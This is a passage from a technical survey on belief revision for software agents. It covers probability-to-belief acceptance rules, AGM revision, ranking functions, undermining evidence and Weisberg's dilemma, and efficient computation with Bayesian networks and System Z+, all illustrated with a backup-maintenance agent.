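With t = 1,023, the doctor can rule out every survival time of 11 months or more, since "exactly one month" is at least 1,024 times as probable as each of them. She therefore believes that Job will live at most ten months. In the lottery, all the tickets have the same probability, so she rules out none.

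Conditionalization removes some answers and leaves the odds among the others unchanged. An agent that has stored the plausibility order of the answers can therefore revise its beliefs without consulting its credences again, by removing the answers that the evidence excludes and keeping the order among the rest. This method satisfies every basic postulate except preservation. Suppose the agent has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a wrong key, a damaged disk and a bug, and t = 4. It rules out a bug because a wrong key is six times as probable. When it learns that the key was right, it no longer rules out a bug, because a damaged disk is only three times as probable.

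### Delgrande's most-probable-worlds rule

Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* gives a rule in which the agent collects worlds from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a confidence level c. If two worlds are equally probable, it takes both or neither. The agent believes whatever is true in all the collected worlds, so its beliefs are closed under logical consequence.

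In a fair lottery, the agent again forms no opinions, but only because of the clause about ties. If the 100 tickets had very slightly different chances and c were 0.95, the agent would believe that the five tickets least likely to win will lose.

Delgrande studies reports from unreliable sensors, which raise or lower the probability of each world without excluding any. Success then holds only eventually, in that enough reports of a proposition will make the agent believe it if its initial probability was positive. For instance, with c = 0.95 the maintenance agent believes B and S at the start, has no opinion on B after one, two or three alarms, and believes that the backup is corrupt after a fourth.

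If the agent learns its evidence for certain, success holds at once, but inclusion and preservation still fail. Using Delgrande's numbers, suppose c is 0.97, "B and S" has probability 0.96, "B and not-S" has 0.02, and the two worlds with a corrupt backup have 0.01 each. The agent needs the first two worlds to reach 0.97, so it believes B but has no opinion on S. When it becomes certain of B, the probability of "B and S" rises to 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. That world is now enough by itself, so the agent starts to believe S. It has gained a new belief about the tool by confirming something it already believed. Delgrande restores inclusion by keeping any world the agent previously considered possible, as long as the evidence doesn't count against it.

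The table shows what happens to the six basic postulates when the agent conditionalizes on evidence it has learned for certain and then applies each rule.

| Acceptance rule | Postulates it keeps | Postulates it can violate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Success, inclusion, extensionality | Closure, consistency, preservation |
| Stability | Closure, success, preservation, consistency, extensionality | Inclusion |
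| Odds | Closure, success, inclusion, consistency, extensionality | Preservation |
| Most probable worlds | Closure, success, consistency, extensionality | Inclusion, preservation |

### Can AGM revision keep up with conditionalization?

Suppose an agent reasons with plain beliefs during the day, because they take little computation, and updates its credences overnight. Its beliefs in the morning should match those it had in the evening, since no new evidence has arrived. Lin and Kelly say that a revision method "tracks" conditionalization if revising the beliefs directly always gives the same result as conditionalizing first and then applying the acceptance rule.

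They proved that AGM revision can't do this under any acceptance rule that they call sensible. A sensible rule meets four conditions:

- For each answer to the question, there is a range of credences at which the agent accepts it.
- There is also a range of credences at which the agent suspends judgment completely.
- The agent's beliefs are always consistent and closed under consequence.
- If the agent accepts an answer, it still accepts it when that answer becomes more probable and the odds among the others stay the same.

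With such a rule, an agent that conditionalizes must sometimes violate inclusion or preservation. Together, the two postulates require that the old beliefs and the evidence determine the new beliefs whenever the evidence contradicts no old belief. But agents with the same beliefs can have different credences. Suppose the first agent has credences of 0.4 in the key, 0.3 in the disk and 0.3 in a bug, while a second has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the stability rule, neither has an opinion about the cause. When both rule out a bug, the first believes that the key was wrong, while the second believes only "the key or the disk". No method that uses only their shared prior beliefs and the evidence can produce both results.

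Mierzewski (2020), in *Probabilistic Stability, AGM Revision Operators and Maximum Entropy*, nevertheless showed how to obtain AGM revision from conditionalization and the stability rule. The agent starts with its beliefs, or its plausibility order, instead of its credences. Many probability functions would produce those beliefs under the stability rule, so the agent picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the beliefs allow. Conditionalizing that function on the evidence and then applying the stability rule always yields an AGM revision.

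Both results can hold because tracking requires agreement whatever credences the agent started with, while Mierzewski's construction requires it only for the most even credences that fit the agent's beliefs. If an agent has no opinion about the three causes, these credences are 1/3 each. Ruling out a bug leaves 1/2 each for the key and the disk, so the agent believes "the key or the disk", as AGM theory requires.

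AGM revision is therefore a reasonable policy for an agent that has stored only its beliefs or a plausibility order. If the agent still has its credences, the policy discards information. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, works out the laws that beliefs follow when an agent instead conditionalizes its credences and keeps the stability rule. A plausibility order on worlds cannot in general represent these revisions, so the laws have to encode some of the arithmetic of probability.

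### Ranks as orders of magnitude

An agent with ranks already has beliefs, but it needs a translation to compare its ranks with probabilities. Spohn suggested that a rank of n corresponds to a probability of the same order as εⁿ, where ε is an infinitesimal. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, develop this idea by writing each world's probability as an expression in powers of ε, such as ε² − 3ε⁴. The world's rank is the lowest power, here 2, because the other terms are negligible by comparison when ε is tiny.

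This reading explains the rules for ranks:

- Multiplying ε² by ε³ gives ε⁵, so ranks add where probabilities multiply.
- Dividing ε⁵ by ε² gives ε³, so a conditional rank is a difference between two ranks.
- Adding ε² and ε⁵ gives something of order ε², so a disjunction takes the lower of the two ranks.

Goldszmidt and Pearl argue that such approximations are often good enough, because most everyday decisions have fairly low stakes while the relevant probabilities range from near certainty to less than one in a million.

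To translate probabilities into ranks, Darwiche and Goldszmidt used an ordinary small number for ε. They gave a proposition rank k if its probability was at most εᵏ but more than εᵏ⁺¹. With ε = 0.1, this rule turns the maintenance agent's starting credences into its starting ranks. But when they compared the two methods on car repair problems, ranks and probabilities sometimes ordered the possible faults differently.

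Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, show how this happens. Suppose four worlds have probabilities of 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969. With ε = 0.2, their ranks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second world has a lower rank than "the third or the fourth", so the agent disbelieves it less, even though it is less probable (0.2308 versus 0.2507). Bringing ε close to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because every positive probability then gets rank 0.

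They therefore impose a condition on each direction of translation:

- From probabilities to ranks: if A is at least as probable as C, the rank of A must not be higher than the rank of C.
- From ranks to probabilities: if A has a lower rank than C, A must be more probable than C.

To meet the first condition, the agent goes through the worlds from most to least probable, starting at rank 0. Each time it passes a world that is more probable than all the remaining worlds together, it moves up one rank. The four worlds then get ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2. Giang and Shenoy prove that no translation satisfying the condition distinguishes more ranks. The rank increases exactly at the boundaries of Leitgeb's stable sets for r = 0.5, because both methods compare a world's probability with the total probability of all less probable worlds.

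This translation preserves the order of the worlds but not the distances between them. It gives the maintenance agent's worlds ranks of 0, 2, 1 and 3, in the usual order from "B and S" to "not-B and not-S", instead of 0, 3, 2 and 5. One rank no longer stands for a factor of ten or any other fixed factor, so a designer can't convert an alarm's likelihood ratio into a number of ranks.

In the other direction, many probability functions satisfy the second condition. Giang and Shenoy choose one that gives the less plausible worlds as much probability as the condition permits. Each world at rank 0 gets a share of 1/(k₀ + 1), where k₀ is the number of worlds at that rank. Each step up to a higher rank i multiplies the share by 1/(kᵢ + 1), and the agent then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The maintenance agent's four worlds, each at a different rank, get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 from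 the most plausible down. Its credence in B is then 2/3, whereas reading the same ranks as powers of 0.1 gives about 0.99. A firmness of 2 is compatible with either figure, so the agent can't tell from ranks alone how much risk it takes when it relies on B.

If an agent converts its ranks into probabilities, conditionalizes, and converts the result back, the worlds end up in the same order as if it had conditionalized the ranks directly. The only difference is that the gaps between ranks disappear.

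### A machine with 1,000 parts

The most serious loss occurs when many small risks add up. Suppose a machine has 1,000 independent parts, each of which has failed with probability 0.001. With ε = 0.1, the statement that a given part has failed has rank 3. "Something has failed" is a disjunction of these 1,000 statements, so it takes the lowest of their ranks, which is also 3. The agent therefore believes that nothing has failed, as firmly as it believes that part 1 works. But the probability that nothing has failed is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

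Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge that closure requires accepting that many small probabilities never accumulate into a strong argument. That holds for infinitesimals, but with ε = 0.1, a thousand probabilities of 0.001 add up to 1, three orders of magnitude larger than any of them.

The acceptance rules disagree widely about this machine. The table treats each combination of working and failed parts as a separate world.

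| Method | What the agent believes |
|---|---|
| Ranks, ε = 0.1 | Nothing has failed. |
| Odds rule, t = 100 | Nothing has failed. |
| Most probable worlds, c = 0.95 | At most three parts have failed. |
| Stability rule, r = 0.5 | At least one part works. |
| Threshold rule, 0.95 | Each part works, but the agent doesn't believe that they all do. |

The odds rule goes wrong in the same way as ranks. "Nothing has failed" is 999 times as probable as the failure of any particular part alone, so the agent rules out each alternative without adding their probabilities. The stability rule does add them, so the agent believes almost nothing. Delgrande's rule gives the most useful summary of the whole machine, but leaves the agent with no opinion on whether part 1 works, despite a credence of 0.999 that it does. The threshold rule gives sensible answers to both questions by abandoning closure.

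### Should belief be closed under conjunction?

Spohn developed ranking theory partly to represent plain belief, and Giang and Shenoy count its closure under consequence as a notable advantage over probability theory. Most philosophers agree, as Genin notes, that an agent will use what it believes as a premise in reasoning and planning. This supports closure, because if the maintenance agent may use B and S as premises separately, it should be able to use them together. With a probability threshold of 0.95, it could infer that any 51 of the machine's parts work, but not that any 52 do, so it would have to count its premises in every argument.

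On this view, the lottery shows that high probability is not enough for belief. A ranking function can give rank 0 to each ticket's winning, so the agent has no opinion on whether any particular ticket will win, and its beliefs stay closed. A defender of ranks can treat the machine the same way, by holding that an agent that doubts that all the parts work should also suspend judgment about each part.

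Kyburg drops closure because every uncertain premise adds to the risk of error. The author in the preface paradox seems reasonable, and so does an engineer who trusts each part but expects a failure somewhere in the machine. An agent that suspended judgment about every part would lose beliefs that are each safe to rely on alone. The probabilist would have the agent keep its credences and calculate the risk whenever it combines many premises.

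How much this matters depends on the number of premises. If there are fewer than ten, and each has at most a 0.001 probability of being false, the probability that any of them is false is below 0.01, so ranks based on powers of ten are off by less than one. Closure is therefore a tolerable approximation for an agent that reasons from a few firm beliefs. An agent that looks after thousands of parts, files or servers needs probabilities, or at least a separate count of its risks, because no ranking function lets it believe that each part works while doubting that they all do.

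## Evidence that undermines earlier evidence

Suppose the maintenance agent's checking tool reports that the backup is corrupt, and the agent stops believing B (the backup is intact). An engineer who hasn't looked at the backup later finds that a fault makes the tool report corruption every time it runs. The agent should go back to believing B, because its only reason for doubting B was a report it would have received whether or not the backup was intact.

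The engineer's news is undermining evidence. It shows that an earlier source was unreliable, which removes that source's support for a conclusion without being evidence for or against the conclusion itself. *Problems for Credulism* (Pryor 2013) gives an example in which someone relies on Ernie to learn the species of an animal called Precious, then hears from Ursula, who may know nothing about Precious, that Ernie was only guessing. A successful test restore would be a different kind of evidence because it would support B directly.

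### Why the belief does not return

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.99 in B and 0.999 in S (the tool works), and responds to the report by changing only its credence in B. It uses Jeffrey's rule to raise its credence in not-B to 0.9. Its credence is then 0.0001 in "B and not-S" and 0.0009 in "not-B and not-S". When the agent becomes certain that the tool is faulty, only these two worlds remain. The second is nine times as probable as the first, so the agent's credence in not-B is still 0.9.

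Ranks give the same result. After the update not-B→1, "B and not-S" has rank 4 and "not-B and not-S" has rank 3. Once the agent rules out the worlds with a working tool, these ranks fall to 1 and 0. The agent still believes with firmness 1 that the backup is corrupt, based on a report from a tool it knows is useless.

The rigidity condition causes this. It keeps every belief conditional on a member of the partition fixed, and Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, proves that any update meeting it keeps independent propositions independent. Suppose A is independent of every member of the partition, so that P(A | Eᵢ) = P(A). After the update:

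- P′(A) = P′(A | E₁) × P′(E₁) + P′(A | E₂) × P′(E₂) + …
- By rigidity, this equals P(A | E₁) × P′(E₁) + P(A | E₂) × P′(E₂) + …
- By independence, this equals P(A) × (P′(E₁) + P′(E₂) + …), which is P(A), because the new probabilities add up to 1.

Rigidity and independence also imply that P′(A | Eᵢ) = P(A), so P′(A | Eᵢ) = P′(A). A is therefore still independent of each Eᵢ, and learning A later does not change the probability of any Eᵢ. In the example, A is not-S and the partition consists of B and not-B.

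The proof for ranks replaces multiplication with addition, and summation with taking the minimum. The new rank of A is the minimum of κ(A | Eᵢ) + κ′(Eᵢ) over all Eᵢ. Because A is independent of the Eᵢ, each κ(A | Eᵢ) equals κ(A), so the new rank is κ(A) plus the minimum of κ′(Eᵢ). That minimum is 0, so the rank of A doesn't change either.

The agent was right to treat B and S as independent at the start, since a fault in the tool is no evidence about a backup the tool hasn't checked. After the report, B and S should depend on each other, but a rigid update on B alone can't create that dependence. The agent would therefore keep its conclusion after losing its only reason for it. This is unwarranted rigidity, even though the agent followed its rule exactly.

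### Weisberg's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg presented the problem as a dilemma between two requirements on updating. Commutativity requires that the order of the evidence not affect an agent's final beliefs. Holism requires that the support an experience gives depend on the agent's background beliefs, so that a report from a tool the agent trusts counts for more than a report from one it believes is faulty.

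Suppose a designer aims for holism by letting the input to Jeffrey's rule depend on what the agent believes about the tool when the report arrives. If the agent learns about the fault first, it ignores the report and keeps the probability of B at 0.99. If the report comes first, the agent trusts it, raises the probability of not-B to 0.9, and leaves it there after learning about the fault. The same two pieces of evidence lead to opposite conclusions, so commutativity fails.

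The designer can restore commutativity by giving the report a fixed strength, for example a factor of 891 on the odds of not-B. The agent then ends with a credence of 0.9 in not-B in either order. But holism now fails, because an agent that already knows its tool always reports corruption still becomes 90% confident of corruption when the tool reports it. With ranks, a fixed strength of 3 has the same effect, since it makes such an agent disbelieve B with firmness 1.

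Huber (2014) reports in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* that Weisberg later extended the argument about undermining to ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns weights to sets of worlds, so an agent can leave part of its weight uncommitted. Suppose an agent with no earlier opinions gives a weight of 0.9 to "the backup is corrupt" after the report and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The engineer's news then gives a weight of 1 to "the tool is faulty". Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies the weights and conjoins the propositions. This gives 0.9 to "the backup is corrupt and the tool is faulty" and 0.1 to "the tool is faulty", so the agent believes the backup is corrupt as strongly as before.

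### Making the report a proposition

The agent can avoid the problem by updating on R, the proposition that the tool reported corruption, and letting the probability of R depend on both whether the backup is corrupt and whether the tool works. Suppose that a faulty tool always reports corruption, and that a working tool always reports it if the backup is corrupt and with probability 0.0001 if the backup is intact. (The original example assumed that a working tool never raises a false alarm.) If one rank stands for a factor of ten, a probability of 0.0001 corresponds to rank 4.

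The table shows the result of conditionalizing on R and then on not-S. An agent with ranks applies Shenoy's rule to its starting ranks of 0, 3, 2 and 5 when it learns R, using the rank of R in each world as the strength of the evidence against that world.

| World | Probability of R | Credence after R | Credence after not-S | Rank of R | Rank after R | Rank after not-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
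| B and S | 0.0001 | 0.0089 | 0 | 4 | 2 | ∞ |
| B and not-S | 1 | 0.0893 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not-B and S | 1 | 0.9009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| not-B and not-S | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

After R, the agent has credence 0.90 in not-B and believes it with firmness 1, as it did when it updated on B alone. But its credence in S has also dropped from 0.999 to 0.91, and the firmness of S from 3 to 1, because a fault would explain the report. When the agent learns that the tool is faulty, its credence in B returns to 0.99 and the firmness of B returns to 2.

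The degree of belief in B returns exactly to its starting value because the faulty tool is just as likely to report corruption in an intact backup as in a corrupt one. A tool that raised alarms at random would give the same result. But if the fault reversed the tool's reports, learning about the fault would turn the report of corruption into evidence for B.

In this case, the method satisfies both of Weisberg's requirements. The agent reaches the same beliefs whether it learns of the report or the fault first, and the effect of R on B depends on what the agent believes about the tool.

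The agent can revise its belief without being certain that the tool is faulty. Suppose a diagnostic test gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the tool is faulty than if it works, which is a strength of 2 against S. The agent's credence in B then rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and it believes B with firmness 1. If the agent instead becomes certain that the tool works, its credence in not-B rises to 0.99 and its firmness to 2. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, calls this second kind of evidence a "promoter" and notes that rigid updates block it too.

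Another benefit is that the agent doesn't overcount repeated reports. Suppose the tool runs three times and reports corruption each time, and a working tool's false alarms are independent. The agent's credence in not-B rises only to 0.91, and it still disbelieves B with firmness 1, because a fault that always produces this report makes three reports as likely as one. An agent that gave each report a fixed strength of 3 would disbelieve B with firmness 7.

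Besides conditioning on the message, the agent has to represent how the message depends on the tool. If the probability of a "corrupt" message depends only on the state of the backup, and not on whether the tool works, news of the fault still does not change the agent's probability for B.

### Did Weisberg misapply the rule?

Huber presents the puzzle as four claims that can't all be true. Before Sophia looks at a sock, her credence that it is red is 0.1. She also regards its colour as independent of the lighting. Looking at the sock raises her credence to 0.9, by Jeffrey's rule applied to "red" and "not red". She then learns that the lighting makes every sock look red, and her credence returns to 0.1.

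Weisberg blames Jeffrey's rule for the contradiction. Huber instead rejects the return to 0.1, because of the second claim. If the rule applies to "red" and "not red", then Sophia's experience directly changed only her credences in those two propositions. As far as she knows, her new confidence could have come from sight, testimony or clairvoyance. Readers of the story know that she looked at the sock, but in the model she doesn't, so she has no reason to treat news about the lighting as relevant. If she also learns that the sock looked red, she can conditionalize on that, and the puzzle disappears. Huber holds that similar reasoning protects ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory.

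This is a convincing defence of the rule, and the calculation with R supports it. In both cases the agent needs some information about where its confidence came from. Checking which other credences the report changed may not reveal every possible underminer because, as Huber notes, effects on such a credence can cancel out. Suppose a faulty tool reported corruption in only about 1% of its checks, whatever the state of the backup. A working tool reports corruption about as often, because about 1% of backups are corrupt. R would therefore leave the agent's credence in S at 0.999, but learning of the fault would still return its credence in B to 0.99.

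Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, likewise argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails, and that a suitable partition allows later evidence to undermine the update. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also defends the rule, using the partition that captures the direct impact of the evidence. In the backup case, the four worlds form such a partition. If the agent directly assigns them the credences in the "after R" column, Jeffrey's rule gives the same result as conditionalizing on R, and learning of the fault then restores its credence in B.

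So Jeffrey's rule permits undermining, but it doesn't tell the agent which partition to use, and choosing one requires some idea of what could discredit the report. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) rejects Weisberg's argument on different grounds, arguing that an agent can use the rule to update particular propositions without assuming rigidity for all its beliefs. It still concludes that the problems of order and of where the inputs come from remain, and that recognizing the role of background information makes them more pressing.

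### Where the input comes from

Miller divides learning into two stages. First, an experience changes some credences in a way that the model doesn't explain, which he calls exogenous changes. The updating rule then determines the resulting endogenous changes. Rigidity restricts only the second stage, so the first can make two previously independent propositions dependent.

Jeffrey had already proposed the kind of partition this needs, for experiences that affect several propositions at once. Its members are conjunctions, such as "the hat is red and dirty" and "the hat is red and not dirty". The rule can't create a dependence between a conjunction and an outside proposition, but the weights the agent gives the conjunctions can make their parts depend on each other.

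The agent has to choose those weights with care, because its credences in the parts don't determine them. Miller gives the example of a ball that someone thinks is red with probability 0.7 and spherical with probability 0.9. The probability that it is both could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. In the backup case, suppose the agent knows only that its new credences should be 0.1 in B and 0.91 in S. Its credence in "B and S" can then be anything from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the agent gives no credence to the tool being faulty without the backup being intact, so learning of the fault would make it certain of B. At 0.1, learning of the fault would make it certain of not-B.

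*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* acknowledges a drawback of this approach. Much of what is interesting about undermining happens when the agent chooses its inputs, and Bayesian theory provides little guidance on that choice. For the maintenance agent, the probabilities of R provide that guidance because they determine all four weights. A designer can estimate these probabilities by testing working and faulty tools on backups whose condition is known.

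A defender of holism can object that R may itself be open to doubt. *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* (Gallow 2014) describes Sabeen, who sees what looks like a red cube and then learns that the room has trick lighting. She could conditionalize on "the cube appears red" instead of "the cube is red". But she might later learn that someone has given her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how colours appear to her. If she began by treating the drug and the appearance as independent, the same problem arises for her belief about the appearance. Miller agrees that conditionalizing on appearances works only if nothing can undermine beliefs about them.

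A software agent faces this problem when its log is wrong, for example because an intruder forged the line that records the tool's report. If the agent has become certain of R, ordinary conditionalization can't remove that certainty when the agent learns of the forgery. The agent should instead condition on the presence of the line in the log, and treat a real report and a forgery as two possible causes. The forgery can start with a very low probability, provided the agent doesn't rule it out. The agent could also misread the log. The designer can't model every possible error, but can reasonably leave out those too rare to affect what the agent does.

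### New updating rules

Gallow thinks that the rule itself needs to change. On his account, an experience can supply evidence that depends on a background theory. If the lighting is normal, Sabeen's evidence is that the cube is red; if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the colour. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the rival theories, exactly one of which is true, and let Eᵢ be the evidence the agent has if Tᵢ is true. His first rule is:

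P′(H) = P(H | T₁ and E₁) × P(T₁) + P(H | T₂ and E₂) × P(T₂) + …

For the maintenance agent, the report is evidence of corruption if the tool works and no evidence if it is faulty. The rule raises the agent's credence in not-B to 1 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.999. When the agent learns of the fault, only the theory that the tool is faulty is left, and its credence in not-B falls to 0.01. The rule therefore allows undermining. However, the rule never changes the agent's credence in any of the theories, so its credence in S stays at 0.999 after the report, even though a working tool had only about a 1% chance of producing that report.

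Gallow's second rule corrects this by multiplying each term by a factor that measures how well the theory predicted the evidence. If the agent calculates these factors from the probability of the report under each theory, they are about 0.91 for a working tool and 90 for a faulty one. Its credences in not-B and S are then both about 0.91, very close to the result of conditionalizing on R. But an agent that knows how probable the report was under each theory could have conditionalized on R directly.

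Huber shows that both rules are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition that combines each theory with its evidence or the negation of that evidence, so they are rigid on that partition. The new rule still helps organize the inputs, because it makes the agent consider what a report would show if its source worked and if it didn't.

Gallow also warns against the shortcut of conditionalizing on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". Suppose Sabeen starts with a credence of 0.9 in normal lighting and thinks the cube equally likely to be red or green. Ruling out "normal lighting and a green cube" raises her credence in trick lighting from 0.1 to about 0.18. The increase is a mistake, because she had no more reason to expect a red appearance under trick lighting than a green one. The corresponding shortcut for the maintenance agent is to conditionalize on "B and S are not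 both true". This is almost exactly right if a faulty tool always reports corruption, but it exaggerates the chance of a fault if a faulty tool reports corruption only half the time.

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) gives up rigidity altogether, for a reason that also concerns how an agent learns something. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and an observer learns that at least one landed heads. If the observer learns this from a sign that gives no other information, the probability of two heads is 1/3. If the observer sees one of the coins land heads, without knowing whose coin it is, the probability is 1/2. Ordinary conditionalization on "at least one landed heads" always gives 1/3. Under Yablo's alternative, "active conditioning", the learning event can also change the probabilities, conditional on that sentence, of the different ways it could be true.

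The usual reply is to add the circumstances of learning to the evidence. If the observer conditionalizes on "the coin on the left landed heads", the observer gets 1/2 without any new rule. Yablo finds nothing definitively wrong with this, but he suspects that a full description of the circumstances is more than a person can consciously work with. This is less of a concern for an agent that automatically logs which tool sent each message, since it can record the circumstances more easily than it can replace conditionalization.

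### What the agent has to store

All these solutions require the agent to keep some connection between its conclusion and the source. Suppose two agents each store only a credence of 0.1 in B and a credence of 0.91 in S. The first got both figures from the tool's report. The second doubts the backup because a test restore failed, and doubts the tool because of an old maintenance note. Both then learn that the tool is faulty. The first should raise its credence in B to 0.99, while the second should leave it at 0.1. Since their stored states are identical, any rule that uses only those states will give at least one of them the wrong answer. The same is true if they instead store only firmnesses of 1 in not-B and in S.

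An agent that has lost track of the source and considers the two histories equally likely could set its credence in B halfway between 0.99 and 0.1, at 0.545. That may be the best it can do, but 0.545 is the wrong credence under either history.

Saving the old value of B and restoring it later doesn't solve the problem either, because other evidence may have arrived in the meantime. Suppose one of the independent monitors raises an alarm after the tool's report, and the alarm divides the odds on B by ten. When the agent learns about the fault, it should discount the report but keep the evidence from the alarm, which leaves B at probability 0.908 and firmness 1. Restoring B to probability 0.99 and firmness 2 would discard that evidence too.

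An agent that stores credences or ranks for all four worlds can handle both cases, because those values include the dependence between B and S. But the four worlds cover only the underminers the designer anticipated. If the agent discovers that the report was about another server, it can't work out from the table how much of its doubt about B came from that report. To remove the report and recalculate, it needs to have stored its starting point and a list of its evidence, as Skyrms suggested, along with the source of each item. Undermining evidence then gives the agent a reason to delete an item, which Skyrms's suggestion lacked.

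## Computation, memory and plans in a working agent

The maintenance agent has so far needed values for only four worlds. Each further yes-or-no question doubles that number, so n questions give 2^n worlds, and thirty give more than a billion. An agent that looks after real servers can't store a probability or a rank for every world.

AGM revision takes no less computation. Almeida and Casals report that its operations are generally co-NP-complete, so under every known method, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with their size. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, notes that a belief set containing all its own consequences is infinite. An entrenchment ordering also has to compare every pair of propositions, and most areas of knowledge are too incomplete and ambiguous to provide one.

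### Networks of local dependencies

Most variables depend directly on only a few others, called their "parents" in a Bayesian network. For each variable, the network stores its probability given each combination of its parents' values. If none of the thirty yes-or-no variables has more than three parents, the network stores at most eight numbers for each, or 240 in total.

Hunter showed that ranks break down in the same way. Suppose that a disk's age (a) affects its health (b), that the backup's condition (d) depends on the health of the disk and of the network (c), and that network health also affects a network alarm (e). The rank of a complete world is then

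κ(a, b, c, d, e) = κ(a, b) + κ(b, c, d) + κ(c, e) − κ(b) − κ(c)

The subtractions correct for counting b and c twice. With yes-or-no variables, the three joint tables have 4, 8 and 4 entries, while a full list of worlds has 32.

To find the probability of a proposition, the agent multiplies the local entries for each world where the proposition is true, then adds the products. With ranks, it adds the local entries for each of these worlds and takes the lowest sum. The table shows both calculations for R, the proposition that the checking tool reports corruption. B is the proposition that the backup is intact, and S is the proposition that the tool works. The figures are those used for undermining evidence.

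| World | Probability together with R | Rank together with R |
|---|---|---|
| B and S | 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 |
| B and not-S | 0.99 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.00099 | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 |
| not-B and S | 0.01 × 0.999 × 1 = 0.00999 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| not-B and not-S | 0.01 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.00001 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 |
| R | sum: 0.011 | minimum: 2 |

In a large network, the agent updates its ranks without listing the possible worlds. Hunter's method passes each change in rank from one variable to its neighbours, adjusts their tables, and passes the change on from there. Several updates can spread through the network at once, and they may arrive in any order. If the evidence is uncertain, the designer attaches an extra variable to the variable the evidence concerns, and the agent learns the extra variable's value with certainty.

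The method works only if no two variables are connected by more than one path. Real systems often break this condition, for example when two backups share both a disk and a network. Exact methods can handle these cases, and using ranks instead of probabilities simplifies the arithmetic, but either way the amount of computation can again grow exponentially.

### Ranks from default rules

Goldszmidt and Pearl's System Z+ can fill in the tables by deriving a complete ranking from a short list of if-then rules. Each rule has a strength δ, which is a whole number. Among the worlds where the "if" part is true, the lowest-ranked world that violates the rule must rank at least δ + 1 above the lowest-ranked world that satisfies it. Many rankings may meet these conditions, and System Z+ picks the one that gives every world its lowest possible rank.

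Suppose a designer writes three rules about a backup job that doesn't check for free space:

1. If the job finished, the backup is intact (strength 1).
2. If the disk was full, the backup is not intact (strength 2).
3. If the disk was full, the job finished anyway (strength 1).

The procedure first looks for rules that can apply and hold in a situation that breaks no rule. Rule 1 qualifies, because a job can finish on a disk with free space and leave an intact backup. Its priority equals its strength, which is 1. Rules 2 and 3 don't qualify, because following all the rules when the disk is full would require the job to finish and the backup to be both intact and not intact.

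With rule 1 set aside, rules 2 and 3 can both hold in a world with a full disk, a finished job and a corrupt backup. That world breaks rule 1, so its rank is one more than rule 1's priority, which is 2. Adding each rule's strength to this rank gives rule 2 a priority of 4 and rule 3 a priority of 3. Every world then gets rank 0 if it breaks no rule, and otherwise one more than the highest priority among the rules it breaks.

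| Disk full | Job finished | Backup intact | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | none | 0 |
| no | no | yes or no | none | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 3 | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 5 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 and 3 | 5 |

An agent that learns only that the job finished believes with firmness 2 that the backup is intact. If it also learns that the disk was full, it believes with firmness 3 that the backup is not intact. System Z+ derives the priority of the full-disk rule over the general one from the rules themselves, without the designer specifying it. This partly answers the complaint that AGM theory requires an ordering but does not specify how to obtain one, although the designer still has to choose the strengths of the rules.

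Only the highest-priority broken rule counts towards a world's rank, so the agent can lose beliefs it has no reason to give up. Suppose the designer adds a fourth rule of strength 1, that a finished job sends an email. If the disk was full and the job finished, the most likely worlds already break rule 1 and have rank 2. Breaking the email rule as well doesn't raise that rank, so the agent has no opinion about whether the email was sent, although a full disk is no reason to doubt it. A related method based on maximum entropy adds up the penalties for all the broken rules, so the agent still believes the email was sent. But Goldszmidt and Pearl note that this method is NP-hard to compute even for very simple rules.

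System Z+ needs much less computation. With n rules, the number of satisfiability tests grows in proportion to n² log n for setting the priorities and to log n for answering each question. A satisfiability test checks whether a set of sentences can all be true together. This is hard in general but fast for Horn rules, which have a list of conditions and a single conclusion. With 1,000 rules, a question takes a few dozen tests at most, however many worlds there are.

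Goldszmidt and Pearl keep the rules separate from the observations, so an agent can withdraw a mistaken observation by deleting it and asking its question again. Uncertain evidence is less convenient because the updated ranking may have no short description in terms of rules, in which case the agent has to repeat the calculation for each new question.

In 1994 Max Henrion and colleagues tested how much accuracy such ranks lose. They diagnosed a car that wouldn't start, using both an ordinary Bayesian network and ranks derived from it. Ranks were about as accurate as the full probabilities at identifying the true fault when faults were rare, but significantly less accurate once the prior probability of a fault rose above 0.03. The maintenance agent could therefore safely use ranks for a 1% chance of a corrupt backup, but not for a fleet of old disks that fail 5% of the time.

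### Recording why each belief is held

A rank or a probability measures how strongly the agent holds a belief. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that instead records the reasons for each belief. A belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists beliefs that the agent must hold and others that it must not hold. The system labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise.

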